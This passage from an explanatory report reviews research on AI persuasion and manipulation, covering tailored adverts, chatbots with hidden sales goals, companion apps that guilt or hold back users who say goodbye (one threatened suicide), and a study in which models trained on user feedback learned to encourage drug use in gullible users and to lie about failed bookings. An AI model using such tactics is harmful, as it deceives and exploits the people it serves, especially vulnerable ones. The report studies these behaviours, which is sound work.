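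Conversational adverts could come closer to the book experiment. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that Smartly, an advertising technology company, was helping to build them for ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page already covers messaging an advertiser through an advert, and states that the advertiser sees only the messages users send it. The 55.5% result suggests that a "Sponsored" label alone may not protect people from a persuasive chatbot. But someone who opens a chat with the sleep-aid company at least knows who is selling, and can go back to ChatGPT to ask about other tablets.

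## Do tailored messages work outside survey experiments?

Researchers know much less about how tailored messages work in everyday life than in surveys. Live tests have found that AI-written adverts and notifications can slightly raise clicks or purchases, but these tests don't separate the effect of tailoring from that of better writing. In a field experiment published in November 2026, a chatbot quietly argued against people's political opinions for eight weeks and hardly changed those opinions.

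Most of the experiments described so far paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past an advert or ask the chatbot about something else. The average effect on everyone a sender tries to reach is therefore

average effect = share who take in the message × effect on those people

If an argument moves its readers by 5 points but only 2% of people read it, public opinion moves by 0.1 of a point.

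Paying people to read adverts can also hide a benefit of tailoring. Suppose 2% of nurses stop to read a generic advert for the sleep aid, 3% stop to read one about night shifts, and 5% of those who stop buy the tablets in either case. The generic advert sells to 0.10% of nurses and the night-shift advert to 0.15%, so tailoring raises sales by half. If an experiment paid every nurse to read one of the adverts, 5% would buy the tablets with either version, and tailoring would appear to have no effect.

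### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known live tests predate LLM-written adverts. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used the pages people had "liked" as a proxy. For example, in an existing database of personality scores, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

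For a British beauty retailer, the researchers showed adverts written for introverts or extraverts to women in both groups. Of 3.1 million women, 390 bought something. Women who saw an advert that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women compared with 10. Matching made no difference to clicks.

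A second campaign advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people who were high or low in openness to experience. People who saw an advert matched to their level of openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one, but the gain came entirely from the less open group. Among the more open people, 0.48% installed it after seeing the advert written for them and 0.54% after seeing the other one, a difference that could be due to chance.

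Both campaigns compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, so they have the same weakness as many of the survey experiments. Only the third campaign, for a puzzle game, included an ordinary advert. The game's likely players were introverted on average, so the researchers replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" with a message that began "Phew! Hard day?". The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. The new message was tailored to the audience's average personality, not to each person, and it may have done better partly because it was more appealing to anyone. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that general appeal doesn't explain the whole gain.

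### Who saw which advert?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these campaigns could not establish cause and effect because other differences between the groups might explain the results. Facebook, like ChatGPT, chooses adverts by auction, and the winner depends partly on the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people within it.

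An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead the sleep-aid company. It aims two equally persuasive adverts at shift workers, one about night shifts and one generic. Whichever advert they see, shift workers who have recently searched for sleep remedies buy 2% of the time, and the others 0.5%. The platform shows each advert to 10,000 people, but it shows the night-shift advert to more of the searchers because it predicts that they will like it.

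| | Night-shift advert | Generic advert |
|---|---|---|
| Recent searchers who see it | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Their purchases | 120 | 80 |
| Others who see it | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Their purchases | 20 | 30 |
| Total purchases | 140 | 110 |

The night-shift advert appears to sell 27% more, although its wording had no effect on anyone. If the platform had sent the searchers the generic advert instead, tailoring would have seemed to reduce sales.

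Later research confirmed that platforms divide audiences this way. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes several Meta employees, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared two or more campaigns. Each person was randomly assigned a campaign they were eligible to see, but Meta's auction determined whether they saw it. The researchers compared the resulting audiences on characteristics such as age, sex and 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user's interests and behaviour. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

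Burtch and colleagues point out that Meta intends each campaign to reach the audience the platform finds best for it. An advertiser usually wants to know which campaign will sell more under those conditions, whether because of its wording or its audience. But because the audiences differ, the comparison can't show whether the wording worked. Meta also offers a test that compares people who can see a campaign with a randomly chosen group who can't, and these groups showed no meaningful imbalance. This test fairly measures an advert's effect, but only among the people the platform chose for it, so it still can't show which of two adverts has the better wording.

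Researchers can reduce the bias by giving both adverts the same budget, audience, bidding rules and position on the page. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these conditions. Burtch and colleagues found 17 more in older records, ran one themselves, and saw no sign of imbalance in any of them.

The published figures give some reason for concern that uneven delivery affected the 2017 results, though it is impossible to say how much. In the crossword campaign, the matching advert reached 18,210 of the less open people, while the mismatched one reached only 8,926. Costs or budgets might explain the gap, but the whole gain came from this group.

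In recent tests, advertising platforms still influenced who saw which advert. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes a test on X of 1,152 adverts that people had made with AI partners, and warns that the platform's automatic bidding sends different adverts to different people. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising system did not distribute the study's adverts at random.

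### Better wording or a better fit?

Meta has tested AI-written advertising text on a large scale. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, all current or former Meta employees, describe a tool that takes an advertiser's text and suggests new versions. Meta's first model for the tool had learned by imitating a set of well-written adverts. The researchers trained a new one, AdLlama, on clicks. They collected past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture and audience settings, and used them to train a reward model that predicts which text will get more clicks. They then adjusted AdLlama to raise the average value of

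r(m, t) − α × length(m) − β × drift

where t is the advertiser's original text, m is the new version and r is the reward model's score. The other terms penalise long adverts and any large departure from the model's earlier way of writing.

From February to April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the model's suggestions. The click rate was about 3.3% of views for those with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The published standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1% to 13% for that increase. Because the advertisers were randomly assigned, uneven delivery of individual adverts doesn't bias the comparison between the two tools.

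The gain came from better wording in general. Meta's formula contains nothing about the reader, whereas the sleep-aid company's included the customer's profile. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that AI beats human copywriters. It doesn't show that sales rose, either. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal, but they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

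In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured sales in experiments by a large international shopping platform, which employed one of the researchers at the time and paid two others as consultants. In December 2023, the platform tested AI-written phone notifications on 13.7 million customers. Employees had previously written these messages, and customers in the comparison group received about 2,000 different ones between them. In the other group, roughly 40% of customers received AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million versions.

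People in the group with AI messages were 3.0% more likely to buy something that day. Since only about 0.16% of people bought anything, this amounts to 48 extra buyers per million. Total sales rose by 1.6%, which could be due to chance. The effect on people who actually received an AI message was probably larger. If the platform chose these recipients at random, sales to them would have risen by about 4%, though this estimate is just as uncertain. Customers also returned fewer of their purchases, so there is no sign that the notifications led them to buy things they regretted.

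The platform wanted more personal notifications, and 2.7 million versions can suit customers better than 2,000. But customers may also have responded because the AI wrote livelier sentences, or because the messages were new and caught their attention. Sending some customers messages written for someone else would show whether personalisation mattered.

The same platform had less success with AI-written titles for its Google adverts. For 12 days in January 2024, it used them for about half of 1.2 million products and sellers' own titles for the rest. Sales of the products with AI titles were 4.5% lower, which could be due to chance, and their adverts got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues think the model, which had no special training in advertising, left out words that shoppers search for. That fits Meta's finding that training on past clicks improved the text.

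A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales by 16.3%, far more than either kind of advertising text. But shoppers without the chatbot got an automatic reply that no help was available, so much of the gain may have come from getting any answer at all. In a separate comparison, shoppers spent 11.5% more with a chatbot that could pass them to a human than with human staff alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

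Other field studies also change several things at once. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a three-week trial with 6.4 million app users in which an AI system chose the timing, content and frequency of phone notifications. Those users received the personalised notifications on top of the standard ones, so the trial can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the effect of sending more messages.

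The evidence from live platforms is clearer for targeting. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced adverts chosen using their data with untargeted ones, and clicks fell sharply.

In one phishing trial, emails that an AI had tailored to each recipient got far more clicks than a generic email, but the tailoring may not explain the difference. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 people, mostly from universities, emails meant to trick them into clicking a link. The tailored emails got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for the generic email. But the generic email was adapted from ordinary spam and had a different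 story and style. Human experts also got 54% by sending everyone in their group the same email, written for students and researchers in general, so a plausible offer may have mattered more than details about each person. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to settle the question.

### The Reddit experiment

People who know they are in a study may be on their guard, so researchers at the University of Zurich ran one without telling the people involved. For about four months in 2024 and 2025, they used AI accounts to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to, based on that person's earlier posts. Some accounts had false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

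The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that the researchers had experimented on users without consent, profiled them and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. Users had come to the forum to talk to other people, sometimes about painful subjects. The researchers replied that the risk of AI manipulation was important enough to study in real conditions, that telling users would have ruined the test, and that they had checked every comment before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action.

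A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, but that personalised comments did little better than generic ones. The researchers then decided not to publish, so these findings are weak evidence, though the survey experiments also found that tailoring a political argument to someone's profile makes it little more persuasive.

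### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a more acceptable way to study ordinary use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information but didn't say what it would be about. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

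For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued with 1,422 people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, always taking the side opposite to the person's own view. It was instructed to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and to keep to one or two sentences. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, each person in one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical survey experiment.

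| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Extra share taking the assistant's side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 pp | 21 pp |

The open conversation's effect was about ten times as large as the quiet one. The researchers had predicted the direction of the quiet effect and tested only for that direction. They call the result statistically significant on that basis, but its confidence interval reaches zero.

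The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up in conversation. After five weeks, only a third of people in the quiet-persuasion group had encountered the subject. For every group, the researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page. Even so, 40% of the quiet-persuasion group never encountered basic income, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter it even less.

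The rarity of these arguments only partly explains the small average effect. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved each of them as much as the open conversation moved people, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), not 0.034. The estimated effect on those who heard the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income contained 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

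The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a participant in the quiet group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. They had planned a second survey a month later but cancelled it, so they don't know how long either effect lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as those in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations after a month, which is still about four times the quiet effect.

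Participants in the quiet group were slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still used it about as much as the others during the study. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried to persuade its users more forcefully would be easier to catch and might lose customers. They also note that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained, and that a company could train a model to persuade as well as instruct it. An effect of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

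The experiment doesn't measure what personal information adds, because people in all three groups who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from another assistant. The results are also less reassuring about shopping than about politics. Weeks may pass before someone mentions economic policy to an assistant, but a person looking for a book or a sleep aid raises the subject herself. People were already looking for books when chatbots steered them towards sponsored ones.

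### Five days of personalised advice

An assistant might become more influential as it gets to know someone. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of a long questionnaire about the lives and personalities of another, and had no personal information about a third. Participants were paid and given set topics, so the study adds repeated contact to a survey experiment but doesn't reproduce ordinary use.

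People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but this happened at much the same rate in all three groups. People in both personalised groups felt that their chatbot knew them better, so they did notice the personalisation. Repeated contact mattered more than personalisation, though the five-day study was short compared with months of private use.

After the first conversation, both personalised groups were about 0.4 of a standard deviation less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people whose chatbot was not personalised. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember, only the instruction to personalise, so the instruction itself may have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest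 among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire.

The chatbot's memory may have led people to reveal more. People in all groups shared more personal details each day, but the number rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them, although people in that group did not report opening up more than the others. In a final task, they also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory. If the first is right, the widower may reveal more each evening to a chatbot that remembers his bad nights, without noticing that he is doing so.

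## Do AI systems use manipulative tactics, and do the tactics work?

Chatbots use manipulative tactics even when their instructions don't mention any, but how often they use them is a poor predictor of how much they influence people. In a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, when a model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic more than tripled, but it changed political opinions about as often as it did without the instruction. On companion apps, the most common tactics were the least effective at keeping people in the chat.

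### A hidden goal in three subjects

In the DeepMind study, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their view of a subject from 0 to 100 before and after receiving one-sided information about it. About a third read this information on six cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a goal they didn't know about, such as promoting one of two investment funds. In the "manipulative" version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "hidden-goal" version, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

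The health experiments resembled the sleep-aid example. Participants who were worried about their sleep chose between two invented tablets. One worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy, and the other was slower and gentler.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an outside group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on a person's sources of information, and casting doubt on their judgement. An LLM checked every reply in the public policy conversations and found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the hidden-goal version's.

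The table gives results calculated from the study's raw counts. "Changed side" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened view" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden-goal version | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
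| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave part of a bonus to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed side | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested a bonus in their chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed side | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

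In finance, both versions clearly beat the cards on all three outcomes. In public policy, both changed more opinions than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. The health results were weaker. The manipulative version persuaded more people to change sides than the cards did, but the hidden-goal version did not, and it was slightly worse than the cards at strengthening views. Neither version clearly increased people's willingness to pay for a supplement.

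The cards alone strengthened the views of 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance, so the model had a much higher baseline to beat in health. Its weak results there therefore don't show that people are harder to persuade about health. The researchers had presented the health cards as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

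Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to put up money in the health and policy experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A company that tested its chatbot only in Britain could therefore misjudge its effect in India.

### More tactics, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how often it succeeds in manipulating people (efficacy). Public policy was the only topic on which they measured both. Instructing the model to manipulate people made the tactics far more common, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

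The instruction sometimes helped. The researchers compared the two versions on twelve outcomes, including whether people signed a petition or asked for professional advice. The manipulative version did clearly better on three: strengthening views in finance, and both measures of opinion in health. It was never clearly better at getting people to act.

One likely reason is that a model with a hidden goal can already persuade people by choosing which facts to mention, so the tactics have less to add. Some tactics may also put people off. Beliefs changed less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

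The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The LLM used to count them correctly classified about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. The outcomes also include everyone who changed their view, so they don't separate people persuaded by a manipulative tactic from people persuaded by a good argument.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and influence in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments or dependence on AI, and in others it had a benign hidden aim or none. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by about 16 points on average,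 some up and some down.

The researchers then scored the transcripts using four existing methods for assessing manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general score for persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Asking a model to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Giving the model the person's profile made little consistent difference.

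A regulator who searched a company's chat records for guilt trips could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most. The sleep-aid company's chatbot might sell tablets by leaving out the cheaper alternatives, without ever mentioning a deadline or a lonely night. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI systems given only a hidden goal steered people towards harmful choices nearly as well as those that used explicit psychological tactics.

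### Do ordinary products do this?

In both of these studies, researchers gave the models hidden goals. Critics can reasonably object that such unusual instructions make the results a poor guide to the chatbots people normally use. Some of DeepMind's results support this objection. In simulated conversations where the model's only task was to help someone decide, it used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal.

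However, a shop that tells its own chatbot to sell a particular mattress puts it in much the same position as DeepMind's hidden-goal version. Testing ordinary products as they are is the best way to find out what they do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* with apps that offer an AI friend or partner.

The researchers focused on goodbyes. In three sets of chatbot records, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from subscriptions or adverts has a reason to delay them.

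The researchers sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Two researchers then classified the replies. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies contained what they considered emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, so an app can evidently offer companionship without these replies.

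The audit resolves only part of the objection. The apps were real and the researchers gave them no instructions, but the users were simulated and each conversation was short. The definition of manipulation was broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which many people say to their friends. Some of the apps offer fictional characters, so when a companion "grabs" the user's arm, it may be role-play. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies wrote these tactics into the models' instructions or the models learned them in training.

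### What "14 times" means

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated their intention to stop using such an app from 0 to 100.

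| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
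| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the "one more thing" line, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The starting average was low because at least three-quarters of people sent nothing after a neutral farewell. On average, the line added about three messages and 82 seconds.

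Even that may overstate the effect of manipulation, because "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer, while "take care" ends the conversation. An honest question might also have kept people talking, but the researchers didn't test one.

The researchers asked people how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" line worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five lines, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry replies, such as "Are you threatening me?", were short. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

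The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening. Much of this engagement therefore came from people trying to leave politely.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't need a long relationship to work. Some people talk to an AI companion for months, though, and guilt might matter more by then.

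The needy and coercive lines could drive customers away, because they sharply raised people's intention to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" line did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tested all five lines would probably choose this one, since it kept people longest and annoyed them least. But people stated these intentions after reading a single exchange, and users might tire of the line if they heard it every night.

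As in the DeepMind study, how often a tactic was used did not reliably predict how well it worked. The two tactics that the apps used most often produced the fewest extra messages. Even the most successful tactic took less than a minute and a half of users' time, which is well short of the "significant harm" that the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires.

### Real users and lasting effects

Some users of companion apps face much more serious pressure than a delayed goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions at ages 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and started sexual exchanges that users didn't want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

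Unlike the audit, the interview study involved real users of commercial products. But the researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences, so the 16 interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. The apps' screens and menus can add to the pressure. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five popular companion apps and found features borrowed from games and many *dark patterns*, which are designs or wording that lead people to act against their own intentions. We can't infer much about general assistants such as ChatGPT from any of this evidence.

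Researchers know little about how long the influence lasts. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only at the end of the conversation. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, followed 120 people for a week after showing them neutral and manipulative replies. After a week, replies that invoked experts or officials scored 0.61 on a persistence index from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for neutral replies.

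This is weak evidence that the effects of manipulation last. The index depends on a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades, and the paper doesn't report how many people still followed the advice. Each participant also saw several kinds of reply, so it is hard to attribute a later change in trust to any one kind.

Another trial gives some reason to doubt that chatting longer leads to a lasting habit. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers assigned 183 people to either talk to an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

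### Which tactics do people notice?

People can resist a tactic more easily if they notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) listed eleven dark patterns in chatbot language, drawing on earlier research and 482 reported incidents. They showed 34 people a pair of replies for each pattern, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

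Participants usually spotted obvious breaches. Thirty-one of the 34 recognised unwanted sexual role-play, and 29 recognised a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed needlessly long answers that drew out the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. People tended to miss a pattern when it looked like ordinary politeness, when they were concentrating on a task, or when they trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement.

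Product promotion was also easy to spot in this study. When someone asked which colour of light would help them sleep, one reply recommended particular lamps with prices, and 31 participants found this manipulative. Yet in the book experiment, only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The results probably differ because Shi and colleagues put a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and asked about manipulation, while a customer usually sees one reply and has no reason to ask whether it is manipulative. The participants in Shi and colleagues' study were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so it can't show what older or less experienced users would notice.

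The study's overall recognition rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 83% but also reports that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. The figures for individual patterns are a better guide.

When participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the reply containing it roughly a fifth of the time, often because they found the reply comforting or convenient. Such preferences can shape later models. Shi and colleagues point out that training on replies people rate as helpful can unintentionally encourage flattery, and similar training can teach a model to single out the users who are easiest to influence.

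In one of the pairs, a user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking their medication and felt they were on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulated them on their courage. One participant found this reply "heart-warming", but felt deceived by it after reading the neutral reply, which advised the user to speak to a healthcare provider.

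## Are vulnerable people singled out, or harmed more?

Some vulnerable people rely heavily on chatbots, and some lose more than others when they are deceived. There is very little evidence on whether AI also persuades them more easily. An experiment with simulated users shows how a chatbot could learn to single out the people it can exploit, even if nobody tells it to.

### Lasting traits and passing states

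Lasting traits, such as old age, disability or long-term poverty, can make a person open to harmful influence. So can temporary states, such as grief, sudden debt, loneliness or a run of sleepless nights. The widower in the sleep-aid example may have been hard to sell to until his wife died. The nurse may have no lasting vulnerability, but she could still make a poor decision after her fifth night shift in a row.

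A chatbot may detect a temporary state more easily than a trait, because people talk about what is troubling them. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested was poor at guessing older users' ages from their chats. The widower might never mention his age, but he may well write at three in the morning that the house is too quiet. Grief and debt can pass, but a chatbot's memory may not be updated when they do, as the pilot by Sun and colleagues suggested. The chatbot might still treat the widower as desperate long after he had started sleeping again.

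Advertisers' interest in people's passing moods is older than chatbots. In 2017 *The Australian*, a newspaper, reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, combined data, and that nobody had used it to target adverts. The report suggests that staff expected teenagers' moods to interest an advertiser, but it doesn't show that any advertiser acted on the information. Even combined data could help an advertiser decide when to show adverts, such as on an evening when many teenagers feel low about going back to school.

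### Learning to exploit two users in a hundred

A chatbot can learn to treat vulnerable users differently even if its owner isn't trying to find them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models to win the approval of simulated users.

The researchers started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Another LLM wrote the openings of thousands of conversations, such as one in which a user tells a chatbot therapist that they are tempted to take drugs. The Llama model replied, and an LLM playing the user rated the reply. The researchers then trained the Llama model to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

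In the first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In another set of conversations, it told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

Real users wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model received background information hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other group rewarded good advice, and their background suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

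A simple sum shows why training can lead to this. Suppose that flattering an exploitable user earns the model 1 point and flattering anyone else costs it 1 point, compared with giving honest advice. For every 100 users, the results are:

| What the model does | Points from 2 exploitable users | Points from 98 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters everyone | +2 | −98 | −96 |
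| Flatters only the exploitable users | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Flattering everyone lowers the average score by 0.96 points per user, while flattering only the exploitable users raises it by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but the training reinforces whichever behaviour scores highest.

The model also has to recognise these users. If it flatters a share h of the exploitable users and a share f of the others, its average gain is 0.02h − 0.98f, which is positive only if h is more than 49 times f. Even a model that recognised every exploitable user would lose on average if it mistook more than about 2% of the others for them. The hints about gullibility in the experiment made recognition easy, but Williams and colleagues still found selective harm when they removed those hints and left other differences between the users.

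A company might not notice the problem, because the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same on existing tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. The researchers added safety examples, which at one point made up 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also used another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

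Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, this reasoning almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

No real people took part. The researchers defined exploitable users by what they rewarded, not by age, poverty or bereavement. The widower might give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that told him he couldn't face the night alone. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. Such a minority seems plausible, but nobody knows how large it is or who belongs to it.

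Harmful behaviour also increased in tests of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are small and old by today's standards, and there seems to be no published repeat of the 2% experiment on current leading models.

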